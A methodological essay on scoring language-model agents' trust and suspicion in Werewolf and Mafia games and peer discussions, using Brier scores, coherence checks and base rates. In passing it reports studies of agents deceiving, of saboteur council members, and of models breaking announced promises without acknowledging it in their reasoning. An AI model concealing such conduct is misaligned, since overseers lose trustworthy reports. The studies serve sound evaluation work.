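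Live games also lose observers as players are killed. Werewolves have good reason to kill whoever suspects them most, so the average score of the surviving villagers can get worse even if no villager's judgment has worsened.

### When to ask

*MafiaScope* (Karpov, 2026) questions agents after every public message. Shindo and colleagues ask at each vote, and the agent gives its reasoning, its vote and its trust scores in a single answer. Li and colleagues ask after the vote and the following night are over.

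Trust probabilities collected after a vote may reflect the vote as much as the opinion behind it. In 32 games that Karpov analysed, innocent agents voted for the top suspect in their latest ranking 64.9% of the time. When agents ranked the players after voting, the player they had just voted for was their top suspect 95.1% of the time. Asking for trust probabilities and a vote in the same answer could have a similar effect, particularly if the agent chooses its vote first.

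The timing also means that an average over all answers mostly reflects early play. In the same 32 games, the villagers' side made 2,539 judgements of other players in round 1 but only 77 in round 3, because most games had ended by then. When agents committed to a role for another player, they were right 42.4% of the time in round 1 and 75.4% in round 3.

Researchers can reduce such imbalances by averaging in stages. Suppose an observer judges one target once, with a squared error of 0.36, and another target four times, with a squared error of 0.04 each time. The plain average over all five answers is 0.104. Shindo and colleagues average within each observer–target pair before averaging across pairs, which would give 0.20 here. Both methods are valid, but two studies that choose differently can report different scores for the same answers.

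### Whether the answer goes back to the agent

An agent that sees its earlier trust scores may play differently because of them. In He, Huang and colleagues' *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026), each Werewolf agent has a table of its beliefs about the other players, and the program inserts this table into the agent's later prompts. When it votes, the agent updates the table and names its target in the same answer. Seeing the table may make the agent more consistent, but the researcher is no longer measuring how it would have judged the players without it.

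Gao and colleagues compared the two arrangements in 200 pairs of games, using the same random seed for both games in a pair. The village won 20.5% of games when the program kept its role probabilities hidden and 39.0% when agents could see a summary of them. Putting beliefs into the prompt can therefore accompany a large change in play, but Gao and colleagues leave the cause open. Villagers using the information to find werewolves may not explain the gain, because showing the probabilities only to the werewolves helped the village more than showing them only to the villagers.

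Showing a model its earlier answer can affect its response to the next probe, even if that answer never enters the game. To measure how an accusation changes an observer's beliefs, Yang and colleagues show the model its previous rating and ask how far the accusation has moved it. They acknowledge that the old rating may act as an anchor. Researchers could instead ask for the two ratings independently, but the model may then reconsider the whole game, making it impossible to tell how much of the change came from the accusation.

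### MafiaScope, step by step

In Karpov's testbed, seven language-model agents play Mafia with two mafiosi, a Doctor and four Villagers. A probe works like this:

1. After a public message or a night action, the program pauses the game.
2. It copies each living agent's message history and adds a question to the copy.
3. The model answers in a fixed format, and the program stores both the full text and the values it extracts.
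4. The program discards the copy and continues the game from the original history.
5. It scores the answers against the true roles, which it has known from the start.

A settings file sets the wording of each question, the maximum answer length, and whether to ask after every message or only after the agent's own turn. The standard questions cover the other players' roles, a ranking of players by suspicion, the agent's next move, the other players' personalities, and how the agent thinks the others see it. Karpov can't check that last answer against roles, so he compares it with what the other agents privately reported. Agents expected to be under suspicion about 1.5 times as often as they were.

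Asking this often takes a lot of compute. The 32 games averaged 631 model calls each for probes and 27 for moves. Asking only about suspicion cuts the compute for probing to about a fifth.

The questions exist only in the copies, so no text from a probe enters the prompts the agent uses to play, and probing shouldn't affect the game. Karpov notes two limits. When a model runs on a company's servers, he can't see whether the extra calls change anything there. When it runs on the researcher's own machine, the probes may still alter how the machine schedules its work, even though the program draws random numbers for them separately and never processes probes and moves in the same batch. Some questions also include the agent's answer from an earlier probe, and Karpov warns that this may make agents look more committed to their views than the evidence warrants.

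In the 32-game set, an agent's top suspect changed between consecutive probes 48.7% of the time, and about half of those changes went back to a suspect the agent had already abandoned. Some of the changes may be noise rather than responses to the latest message. Karpov hasn't measured how often an agent gives different answers to the same question at the same point in a game.

Agents' stated confidence was also much too high. In the 32 games, guesses made with 40–59% confidence were right 43% of the time, and those made with 60–79% confidence were right 46% of the time. The 994 guesses made with 80–99% confidence were right 54.6% of the time, about thirty points below their average confidence. If agents had stated 85% for all 994, the Brier score for those guesses would have been 0.340, compared with 0.248 if they had stated 54.6%. The overall Brier score for the 32 games was 0.283. About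 46% of all guesses were correct, so an agent that always stated 46% would have scored 0.249.

These scores measure confidence in a role label, which isn't the same as trust. Suppose an agent says it is 60% confident that a player is a Villager, and the player is the Doctor. The guess is wrong, with a squared error of 0.36. But Villagers and the Doctor are on the same side, so the agent's trust in the player was at least 0.6, and the squared error of that trust is at most 0.16. The exact value depends on how the agent would have split the remaining 40% between "Doctor" and "Mafia", which it didn't report.

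### Do the suspicions add up?

If exactly k of the targets are impostors, an observer's suspicions should sum to k. This is because the outcomes, coded 1 for impostors and 0 for honest players, always add up to k, and the expected value of that total is the sum of the individual probabilities. When the village removes a werewolf and the moderator reveals the role, the suspicions about the remaining players should sum to one less than before. If roles stay secret, the suspicions about living and removed players together should still sum to k.

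Language models often fail this kind of test. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the probabilities of related events based on stock returns, then calculated the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. They found substantial inconsistency, and irrelevant details in the prompt could make it ten times worse. Suppose an agent gives each of five players a suspicion of 0.5 when there is only one impostor. It should be willing to pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a given player is the impostor. Someone who sells it one ticket for each player collects $2.50 and pays out $1, whoever the impostor is. This check doesn't require the true roles, so a researcher can run it during the game.

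Inconsistent suspicions also have a price in Brier score, which is easy to calculate. Let S be the sum of the suspicions for n targets, and let

d = (S − k) / n.

Subtracting d from every suspicion makes the sum equal to k. The average squared error then changes by

−2d(S − k)/n + d² = −2d² + d² = −d²,

whichever players are the impostors. In the example, S is 2.5, so d is 0.3. Lowering every suspicion from 0.5 to 0.2 improves the Brier score by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. The observer has learned nothing about who the impostor is, and still can't tell any of the players apart.

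Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved a general version of this result in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. Under any continuous, strictly proper score, every set of probabilities that breaks the rules of probability has a consistent alternative that scores better in every possible outcome. For the Brier score, the consistent set closest to the original in squared distance is always such an alternative. Subtracting d gives this set as long as every suspicion stays between 0 and 1. If a suspicion would fall outside that range, the researcher has to set it to the nearest limit and spread the rest of the correction over the others.

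Multiplying all the probabilities by the same number is a more common way to rescale them, but it has no such guarantee. For example, if there is one impostor, suspicions of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 should sum to 1 but sum to 2. Subtracting 0.2 from each gives 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, while halving them gives 0.45, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10.

| Suspicions | Brier score if the first player is the impostor | Brier score if the last player is the impostor |
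|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.064 | 0.344 |
| After subtracting 0.2 | 0.024 | 0.304 |
| After halving | 0.076 | 0.216 |

Halving worsens this observer's score when her main suspect is guilty, because it turns a confident, correct suspicion into a hesitant one. When she is badly wrong, it improves her score more than subtraction does. A researcher who rescales suspicions should therefore also report the original score, which measures the numbers the agent gave. The rescaled score measures how useful those numbers would be to someone who fixed the arithmetic.

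### Missing answers and refusals

A model may refuse to judge a player, reach the length limit, or answer in a format that the program can't read. In an older batch of Karpov's games, a limit of 400 tokens (word fragments) cut off 73% of the answers about roles. His repair program kept whatever was complete before the cut, so it lost the players at the end of the list. Raising the limit to 960 tokens solved that problem, but only 13,815 of the 20,199 probes in the 32-game set produced a usable answer. Karpov checked the ten games with almost no missing answers and found that their main results fell within the confidence intervals for the full set.

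How missing answers are handled can affect scores more than a real difference between two agents. In the first worked example, the observer gives the only impostor a suspicion of 0.6 and each of the four honest players 0.1, for a score of 0.04. If one of her five answers were missing, her score would depend on how the gap was handled.

| Treatment of the gap | Score if the impostor is missing | Score if an honest player is missing |
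|---|---|---|
| Leave the player out | 0.010 | 0.048 |
| Fill in 0.5 | 0.058 | 0.088 |
| Fill in the base rate, 0.2 | 0.136 | 0.046 |
| Fill in whatever makes the sum 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

The last method recovers the right score here only because the observer's full set of answers was consistent and just one was missing. Leaving players out does no harm if the gaps occur at random. If each of the five players is equally likely to be missing, the average is again 0.04. But leaving players out makes a model look better than it is if it fails mostly on difficult cases. Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by forcing answers into one of seven labels and repeating failed calls, and 35 of their 40 configurations answered at least 99% of the questions. Some of the remaining failures came from models that reasoned until they hit the length limit, which probably happens more often when the evidence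 is confusing.

Karpov's agents may also answer "Unknown", and he excludes those answers when he measures calibration. Among agents on the villagers' side, they made up 74.9% of answers in the first round, 23.1% in the second, and 0.6% in the third. The first-round calibration results therefore cover only the minority of cases in which an agent gave a judgment. His measure of how many mafiosi the agents identify counts "Unknown" as a miss, and it rises from 5.4% to 60.9% over these three rounds. Much of that increase must come from agents starting to answer, since the accuracy of their actual guesses rose only from 47.6% to 58.4%.

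A probability probe doesn't need an "Unknown" option, because an agent without evidence can give the base rate. If a study allows "Unknown", the researcher can replace each such answer with the base rate, so that an agent gains nothing by abstaining when it could have made a better estimate.

### Repeated probes and smoothing

If an agent answers the same question differently each time, a researcher can ask it several times and average the answers. The Brier score of the averaged answer is never worse than the average score of the separate answers. Suppose an agent's suspicion of an impostor is first 0.4 and then 0.8. The squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20, while the mean answer of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.16. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the two answers, and averaging removes it whether the target is guilty or innocent.

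Averaging an agent's answers over ten probes gives it an advantage over an agent that answers once. The average may be a better estimate of the model's typical judgment, but an agent in a game usually acts on a single noisy response. Reporting scores for both the averaged and the single responses shows how much of the error is due to instability.

Some of this variation remains even if the researcher sets the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Li and colleagues note that the model they used can then still respond differently to the same prompt. When they replayed days of their Werewolf games without changing anything, the reliability ratings differed from the originals by an average of 0.62 points on the ten-point scale, partly because the replayed discussions took a different course. The researchers therefore compared their experimental changes with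 these unaltered replays.

Smoothing combines answers from different moments. Each new value is a weighted average of the agent's latest answer and the previous smoothed value. The Werewolf benchmark WOLF applies this technique to suspicion. Smoothing reduces noise, but it also delays the effect of new evidence. Suppose an observer's smoothed suspicion of a werewolf is 0.2, and the Seer's testimony raises her answer to 0.9. Smoothing with equal weights records 0.55, which gives a squared error of 0.2025, while her unsmoothed answer would have scored 0.01.

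Scoring smoothed values also means that an honest answer no longer gives the best expected score. Suppose the previous smoothed value is 0.2 and the observer now believes the probability is 0.6. If she answers 0.6, the new smoothed value, which is the one scored, is 0.4. She would have to answer 1 to bring it to 0.6. A study can still use smoothing to graph more clearly how suspicion develops, as long as it calculates the Brier score from the original answers.

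## What should a stated trust be checked against?

Suppose an observer in Werewolf gives Blue a trust score of 0.8. To compute a Brier score, a researcher has to decide which event the 0.8 was about. It could be about Blue's hidden role, whether Blue's last statement was deceptive, whether Blue will keep a promise, or whether Blue's answer is correct.

### One player, four outcomes

Suppose Blue is the Doctor. The werewolves want to kill the Doctor, so when the others ask about her role, Blue says she is an ordinary Villager. She also accuses Red, who is innocent, of being a werewolf, and she promises to vote against him, which she does.

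| Event | Did it happen? | Squared error of a trust score of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue is on the village's side | Yes | 0.04 |
| Blue told the truth about her role | No | 0.64 |
| Blue voted as she had promised | Yes | 0.04 |
| Blue's accusation was correct | No | 0.64 |

An observer who understood Blue well would have given these events quite different probabilities. If the probe is only "How far do you trust Blue?", each model has to decide what "trust" means, and two models that understand Blue equally well may get very different scores.

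Doctors seem to attract suspicion. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) asked players how likely each statement was to be deceptive. Average suspicion was 60.8% for Doctors' statements and 53.3% for werewolves', though Doctors made only 39 statements. The Doctors themselves labelled 27 of the 39 as deceptive. If observers had given each of these statements a suspicion of 0.608, their Brier score would be 0.22 against the Doctors' own labels and 0.37 against the Doctors' true side. The same number would be close to calibrated as a forecast of deception but badly wrong as a forecast of role.

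### What a hidden role can and can't settle

A stated trust is easiest to score against the other player's hidden role. The role has only two values once the researcher groups roles by side, it never changes during the game, and the game program records it, so nobody has to judge who was honest.

A player on the village's side can still make unreliable accusations. In an eight-player game with two werewolves, a Villager who accuses another player at random is right two times in seven. An observer who is certain that she is honest gets a perfect Brier score of 0 when that trust is checked against her role. If the observer is also certain that her accusation is correct, its score on that question averages 5/7, or about 0.71, whereas a probability of 2/7 would average about 0.20. A werewolf can also make a correct accusation, by betraying its partner to look innocent.

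Scoring stated trust against players' roles measures how well an observer identifies the enemy. That skill matters most when the village votes, but the score doesn't measure whether the observer knows whose reasoning to follow.

### Statements that speakers label themselves

A program can check a claim such as "I am a Villager" against the speaker's role, but it can't check "I suspect Red" that way, because that statement is deceptive only if the speaker doesn't suspect Red. Nor can it check a statement that misleads by leaving something out. The experimenter can instead ask the speaker privately whether such a statement was deceptive.

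If stated trust is checked against speakers' own labels of their statements, a deceiver may deny deceiving. Speakers may also disagree about what counts as deception. In WOLF, ordinary Villagers labelled their own statements deceptive almost as often as werewolves did. Suppose speakers mislabel one in five of their honest statements and one in five of their deceptive ones. An observer that always knows the truth and answers 0 or 1 accordingly then scores 0.20 instead of 0. It could improve its score to 0.16 by answering 0.2 and 0.8. The Brier score is still proper here, but it measures how well the observer predicts whether the speaker will admit to deception. An observer that runs on the same model as the speaker may predict this well simply because the two share an idea of what "deceptive" means.

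### Promises

Promises are easier to check, because a researcher can compare what an agent announced with what it did. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on six games in which players announce their moves publicly and then choose privately. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The researchers assigned these announcements, so models may break promises they make themselves more or less often.

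A broken promise isn't always a betrayal either. In one of the games, players choose whether to go to a bar that is only enjoyable if fewer than half of them go. If the bar is crowded, a player who said it would go but stayed home has broken its word without hurting anybody. Shi and colleagues therefore sorted broken promises by their effect on the player and on the group. They also found that most of the models usually broke promises without acknowledging it in their written reasoning, which is another reason to be wary of asking agents to label their own deception.

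### One answer says little about a peer

In a cooperative discussion there may be no impostor at all, and the usual outcome is whether a peer's answer is correct. Suppose Blue is now an agent that gets 70% of questions right, and an observer knows this but can't judge the question at hand. The observer states 0.7. Its squared error is 0.09 when Blue is right and 0.49 when Blue is wrong, so it averages

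0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

The score of 0.21 is the term q(1 − q) from the proof that the Brier score is proper, and nobody who relies only on Blue's overall record can do better. An observer who can check some of the answers can score below 0.21 by trusting Blue more on the sound ones and less on the others.

A single outcome can't show that 0.7 was the right number. An observer who always states 1 has an average Brier score of 0.30, which is clearly worse than the perfect forecaster's, but has a 70% chance of beating the perfect forecaster on any one question. After 20 questions, the perfect forecaster has about an 89% chance of being ahead. Smaller mistakes take far more questions to detect. The perfect forecaster's expected advantage over an observer who always states 0.6 is only 0.01 per question, and it takes about 340 questions for this advantage to reach twice its standard error.

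To check whether the observer has judged Blue's general reliability correctly, the researcher can have Blue answer a few hundred questions and compare the observer's 0.7 with the share Blue got right. Using that many answers removes most of the effect of luck. The result is no longer a Brier score, though, so she shouldn't average it with scores for single answers.

### Recognising the most reliable peer

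Agents can also learn about each other from past answers. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, showed models five earlier questions with the answers that each of four peers had given. The history didn't include the correct answers, so the model had to work out for itself who had been right. The method has two steps:

1. The model sees only the history and names the most trustworthy peer.
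2. It then receives its own conclusion from the first step, a new question and the peers' answers to it, and gives a final answer.

The researchers separated the steps because models that saw everything at once tended to ignore the history. They had found this in a simpler test with two peers, one always right and one always wrong. After training a small model to answer maths problems in this setting, they swapped the peers' behaviour on the new question, so the peer with the perfect record was now wrong. The model's accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, so it was evidently relying on the peers' arguments and giving little weight to who made them.

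To test directly whether models can recognize a reliable peer, Zhou, Song and colleagues built all four peers from the same model. One peer justified the correct answer every time and the other three argued for wrong ones, so guessing would identify the reliable peer 25% of the time. On general-knowledge questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the five models they tested identified it between 82% and 100% of the time. On harder science questions from GPQA, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash scored 85% to 92.5%, while two small Qwen models that the researchers had trained for the task scored 40% to 52.5%.

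These results are good, but the problem was easy because one peer was always right and the other three were always wrong. A model that can solve even one of the five old questions can identify the reliable peer. Real peers usually differ less in accuracy. If one peer is right 75% of the time and another 65%, the better peer gets more of the five questions right only about half the time. They tie 26% of the time, and the worse peer gets more right 24% of the time. The GPQA test also had only 40 questions, so each one moved the result by 2.5 percentage points.

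If a model names one peer instead of giving probabilities, we can compute a Brier score by treating its trust as 1 for that peer and 0 for the other three. A wrong choice then produces two errors of size 1 among four peers, for a score of 0.5. A model that names the right peer 92.5% of the time averages 0.04, and one that is right 52.5% of the time averages 0.24. The second model's score is worse than the 0.19 it would get by giving every peer 0.25, even though it picks the right peer twice as often as chance. Asking for a probability for each peer would avoid this penalty.

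A peer's record can also be a poor guide to whether its current answer is right. When the researchers swapped the peers' behaviour in the two-step method, with only the peers' final answers visible, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 96.7% to 46.7%. GPT-5-mini's fell only from 85.6% to 81.1%. Gemini's trust was well founded when scored against that peer's record, but badly misplaced when scored against the peer's current answer.

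### Estimating reliability from outside

A researcher who wants a reference value for each agent's reliability can calculate one without asking the agents. Stan and Napoletano do this for their councils of models, using questions with known answers. They count the moves in which a member supported the truth, by proposing the right answer or challenging a wrong one, and divide by all its informative moves. They then adjust this share according to how far it lies from the council's average. If the adjusted reliability is μ, a member's vote between two answers gets the weight

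log(μ / (1 − μ)).

A member with a reliability of 0.8 gets a weight of 1.39, and one with 0.2 gets the opposite weight, −1.39.

The three members of the main council had reliabilities of about 0.74, 0.68 and 0.68. Such estimates come from about 25 labelled questions, a small sample for ranking similar agents. If each question counts once, an estimate of 0.74 has a standard error of about 0.09, which is larger than the differences between these members. The estimates are still precise enough to identify a saboteur, since corrupted members scored 0.18 to 0.24 and genuine members in the same discussions scored 0.55 to 0.66.

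Using the share of votes as the stated probability gave the council a Brier score of 0.212, and weighting the members improved it to 0.181. Both scores are based on whether the council's answer was right, so they don't measure the accuracy of any member's trust in another.

The reliabilities also show how much the members' mistakes overlap. If the three made mistakes independently, a unanimous answer to a yes-or-no question would be wrong about 7% of the time. In the experiments, unanimous councils were wrong 18% of the time. Shared training and discussion probably each account for part of the gap.

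Known answers matter most when saboteurs are in the majority. Stan and Napoletano tried a standard method that infers reliability purely from who agrees with whom. With two saboteurs among three members, it was right on only 17.8% of yes-or-no questions. Without known answers, the method could not distinguish between two reliable members outvoting a saboteur and two saboteurs outvoting a reliable member, because both fit the votes equally well.

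### When nobody learns the truth

In an open discussion, nobody may ever find out whether Blue's advice was good. Economists have devised ways to reward honest reports in such cases by comparing people's reports with each other.

The first is peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* for reviews of products and sellers. Each person reports an impression, the system turns it into a forecast of what another person will report, and a proper scoring rule scores the forecast. Suppose two observers read Blue's argument. Earlier cases show that when one observer finds an argument sound, the other has an 80% chance of reporting "sound", and that when one finds it unsound, this chance is 40%. The system therefore converts "sound" into a forecast of 0.8 and "unsound" into 0.4. An observer who finds the argument sound expects a Brier score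 of 0.16 if she says so and 0.16 + 0.4² = 0.32 if she says "unsound". Lower scores are better, so she should expect to do better by being honest, as long as the other observer is honest too.

Honest reporting is no longer better if the other observer says "sound" every time, because anyone who also says "sound" then scores 0.04, whatever she thinks of the argument. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of the method, since empty agreement can score at least as well as the truth. Werewolves could easily exploit it because they can agree on their reports in advance.

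Peer prediction also requires a model of how people's impressions are related. The Bayesian truth serum, introduced in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004), removes this requirement by asking respondents for their own answer and a prediction of how everyone will answer. An answer scores the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, and respondents score more for accurate predictions. Suppose 60% of observers call Blue reliable and 40% call Blue unreliable, but everyone had predicted 75% and 25%. "Unreliable" scores log(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, because it is more common than predicted, while "reliable" scores log(0.60/0.75), or −0.22.

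Answering honestly raises a player's expected score under this rule because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who distrusts Blue expects more distrust in the group than someone who trusts Blue does, so she expects her own answer to be more common than the group predicts. Prelec's guarantee applies to large groups, but a game of Werewolf has about six villagers.

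### Does this work for language models?

Two papers report encouraging results. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, scored each model's answer by how much it helped a small third model predict another model's answer. Training with these scores restored most of the accuracy that a model had lost when it was trained to deceive. But only one of the four participants they compared had instructions to deceive, and their theorems don't cover deceivers who cooperate. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth serum as a training reward, with many responses from one model as the respondents. After training, the model changed 4% of its answers under pressure from a user, down from 23%.

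The Bayesian truth serum does worse at the separate task of picking out the right answer. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four language models judge 871 code-review items. Every version of the serum was about one percentage point less accurate than a simple majority vote. But the serum reduced calibration error by 21% to 32%, apparently because it lowered the confidence of the most overconfident judgements.

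The two sets of results are compatible. Mytsyk and colleagues note that their reward concerns the model's own belief, which may be false. A truth serum can encourage a model to report its belief, but it can't correct a mistake that all the respondents share.

Language models share many mistakes. Liu points out that their training data is largely the same, which violates the assumption that their answers are independent given the truth. If four models learned the same error from the same web pages, their four answers are little more evidence than one answer would be. Liu adds that models aren't strategic players and that the confidence they state may not reflect a coherent belief.

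*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested a related rule, which picks whichever answer is more common than the models predicted. The rule works only if a minority know the truth and foresee the majority's mistake. On a small set of very hard questions, doing the opposite of what it recommended was right 80% of the time. The models also agreed more often than chance when the researchers showed them random strings of characters and made them pick a letter, so shared knowledge can't be the only reason they answer alike.

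Agreement between models is better evidence of correctness on some questions than on others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best single model. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement was a very good sign of correctness in competition mathematics, where two models rarely make the same mistake. Agreement is weaker evidence in judgments of trust, because if the only possible verdicts on Blue are "reliable" and "unreliable", any two observers who are wrong about Blue must agree.

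Agreement is even weaker evidence after discussion. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026), three agents answered medical exam questions before and after consulting one another. When they had agreed from the start, their final answer was right 81% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. When they had been split two to one and consultation made them unanimous, it was right only 58% to 63% of the time. A researcher who has to use agreement in place of the truth should therefore collect each observer's opinion of Blue before the observers hear from one another.

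## Why does the same Brier score mean different things in different games?

Suppose two researchers question their agents in private, score every target against its true role, and both report a Brier score of 0.18. One studied a game with one impostor among five targets, and the other a game with three among eight. An observer who ignored the conversation and gave every target the same probability of being an impostor could have scored as low as 0.16 in the five-target game and 0.234 in the eight-target game. The agents therefore did worse than this observer in the five-target game and better in the eight-target game.

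### The base-rate forecast

The base-rate forecast gives every target a suspicion of r, the share of targets who are impostors. Because it states the true frequency, its Brier score is just r(1 − r), which is highest, at 0.25, when half the targets are impostors and falls towards 0 as impostors become rarer. The Brier skill score compares an observer with such a reference:

Brier skill score = 1 − (observer's Brier score / reference's Brier score).

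A perfect observer has a skill of 1, one who matches the reference has 0, and one who does worse than the reference has a negative skill. The table shows the skill that corresponds to a Brier score of 0.18 in four games.

| Game | Score of the base-rate forecast | Skill of an observer who scores 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| One impostor among ten targets | 0.09 | −1.00 |
| One among five | 0.16 | −0.125 |
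| Three among eight | 0.234 | 0.23 |
| One among two | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Weather forecasters have the same problem. Mason (2008), in *Understanding forecast verification statistics*, says that a Brier score of 0.1 is more impressive if the event happens about half the time than if it almost never happens, because a forecaster soon learns to give a rare event a low probability every day.

The base rate can easily affect a Brier score more than the quality of the forecasts does. Hoessly calculates that if an event's true probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the expected score of a perfect forecast, which states the true probability, rises by 0.07. Misstating the probability by 0.1 adds only 0.01. He also simulated forecasts using American health data, in which about 7% of people had osteoporosis and 26% smoked. A model that overstated everyone's risk of osteoporosis by 0.1 had a median score of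 0.064, while perfect forecasts of smoking had a median of 0.168.

In a cooperative discussion, the base rate is the share of a peer's answers that are correct. Always forecasting that rate gives a Brier score of 0.09 for a peer who is right 90% of the time and 0.24 for one who is right 60% of the time.

Participants can have different base rates even when they all answer the same questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 language models and one human volunteer, and scored their confidence in their own answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 and the volunteer scored 0.105. But Gemini got 82.7% of the answers right, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. The volunteer got 70.5% right, so the same strategy would have scored 0.208. Gemini's skill, the fraction by which it improved on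 its constant forecast, was therefore about 0.28, and the volunteer's was about 0.50.

### Zero skill doesn't always mean no insight

An observer can match the base-rate forecast's score and still tell the players apart to some extent. Breaking the Brier score into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty shows how. Murphy (1973) introduced this breakdown in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, calling miscalibration "reliability" and discrimination "resolution". The name "reliability" is a little confusing, because a low value is good.

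Suppose an observer gives each suspicion pₖ to a share wₖ of her targets, and a fraction fₖ of those targets turn out to be impostors. Then

- miscalibration = the sum of wₖ(fₖ − pₖ)²,
- discrimination = the sum of wₖ(fₖ − r)²,
- uncertainty = r(1 − r),

and her Brier score is miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Say she gives ten targets a suspicion of 0.1, and two of them are impostors. She gives another ten 0.5, and four of them are impostors. Six of the 20 targets are impostors, so r is 0.3. The calculation is

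- miscalibration: ½(0.2 − 0.1)² + ½(0.4 − 0.5)² = 0.01,
- discrimination: ½(0.2 − 0.3)² + ½(0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.01,
- uncertainty: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

Her score is 0.21, exactly that of the base-rate forecast, and her skill is zero. Yet the players she gave 0.5 were twice as likely to be impostors as those she gave 0.1. Dividing the breakdown by the uncertainty shows why the skill score misses this:

Brier skill score = (discrimination − miscalibration) / uncertainty.

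What she gained by distinguishing between players, she lost by exaggerating the difference.

The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can repair miscalibration afterwards but can't add discrimination. Someone who learned from earlier games that this observer's 0.1 means 0.2 and her 0.5 means 0.4 could substitute those numbers and score 0.20. No such correction would help an observer who says 0.3 about everybody.

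People often treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, even in software manuals. The developers of scikit-learn, a widely used Python machine learning library, wrote in an older manual page for *sklearn.metrics.brier_score_loss* that lower Brier scores mean better calibrated predictions. The current page doesn't have that sentence.

Murphy's terms can be misleading when observers use many different numbers. Suppose the observer had stated 20 slightly different suspicions, each once. The frequency of impostors at each number would then be 0 or 1, which would change both miscalibration and discrimination. Discrimination would be 0.21, the highest value possible here, even if she had chosen the numbers at random. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns more generally that a breakdown calculated from a sample overstates how good the forecasts could become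 after correction.

Researchers usually group similar answers, but then the terms of the decomposition may not add up to the Brier score. For example, if an agent gives an innocent player a probability of 0 of being an impostor and gives an impostor 0.2, its score is 0.32, but replacing both answers with their average, 0.1, gives 0.41. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, avoids the mismatch by calculating the terms as differences between scores. Miscalibration is the original forecast's score minus the corrected forecast's score, and discrimination is the base-rate forecast's score minus the corrected forecast's score. In the example with 20 targets, both are 0.21 − 0.20, or 0.01.

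Nechepurenko and Shuvalov applied Murphy's breakdown to language-model agents, because two team arrangements might get the same total score for different reasons. They predicted in advance how each of five arrangements would do on calibration and discrimination, and three of the five predictions held. But with only 100 questions, no difference between any two arrangements was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

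### Pooling games with different base rates

Researchers often combine games of several sizes to get more data. If they use one base rate for all the games, the skill score can overstate an observer's insight.

Suppose an observer judges equally many targets in a game where 10% of them are impostors and in another where 50% are. She knows the rules, states the base rate for every target, and never distinguishes one player from another. She scores 0.09 in one game and 0.25 in the other, for an average of 0.17. Across both games 30% of the targets are impostors, so the pooled base rate gives a reference score of 0.21. Her apparent skill is

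1 − 0.17 / 0.21 = 0.19,

although she has no skill in either game. Murphy's breakdown contains the same false credit. She appears to have a discrimination of 0.04, because her two forecasts correctly separate the games, and the calculation treats this like separating the players.

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined a planet with two small islands where forecasters can know each island's climate but cannot predict its weather from one day to the next. They simulated 40,000 days of temperatures and forecasts on each island, with each day's forecast unrelated to that day's actual weather. When they pooled the islands, the forecasts misleadingly appeared skilful, and this apparent skill increased with the difference between the climates. For example, if temperatures are above zero on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other, knowing the climates is enough for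 an apparent skill of nearly one half.

Hamill and Juras also found this effect in real forecasts, using 25 winters of rain forecasts for the United States and a different skill measure for yes-or-no forecasts. The skill score was 0.415 when they pooled all locations, but only about 0.28 when they divided the country into six groups by how often it rained and averaged the groups' scores.

The same problem can arise within Werewolf alone, because the base rate changes as players leave. In the eight-player version, a Villager starts with two werewolves among seven targets. After one night killing and one vote, she has five living targets. The base rate among them is 0.4 if the village voted out an innocent player and 0.2 if it voted out a werewolf. If she only counts the remaining werewolves and gives every target the base rate, she scores 0.24 in the first case and 0.16 in the second. If both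 cases are equally common, she averages 0.20 against a pooled reference of 0.21, so she gets a skill score of about 0.05 just from counting.

Pooling scores across games can also reverse a comparison between observers. Suppose observer A scores 0.08 in an easy game and 0.20 in a hard one, and observer B scores 0.09 and 0.22. A is better in both games, but if 80% of A's targets are in the hard game and 80% of B's are in the easy one, A averages 0.176 and B averages 0.116, which makes B look better. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

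Coding outcomes as trust or suspicion makes no difference to the Brier score, but it can change a pooled skill score. Suppose a researcher combines a game in which 20% of targets are impostors with a cooperative task in which peers are right 80% of the time. An observer who always forecasts the base rate scores 0.16 in both. If the researcher codes impostors and wrong answers as 1, the pooled rate is 0.2, the reference score is 0.16, and the observer's skill score is 0. If the researcher codes impostors and *right* answers as 1, the pooled rate is 0.5, the reference score is 0.25, and the observer's skill score is 0.36.

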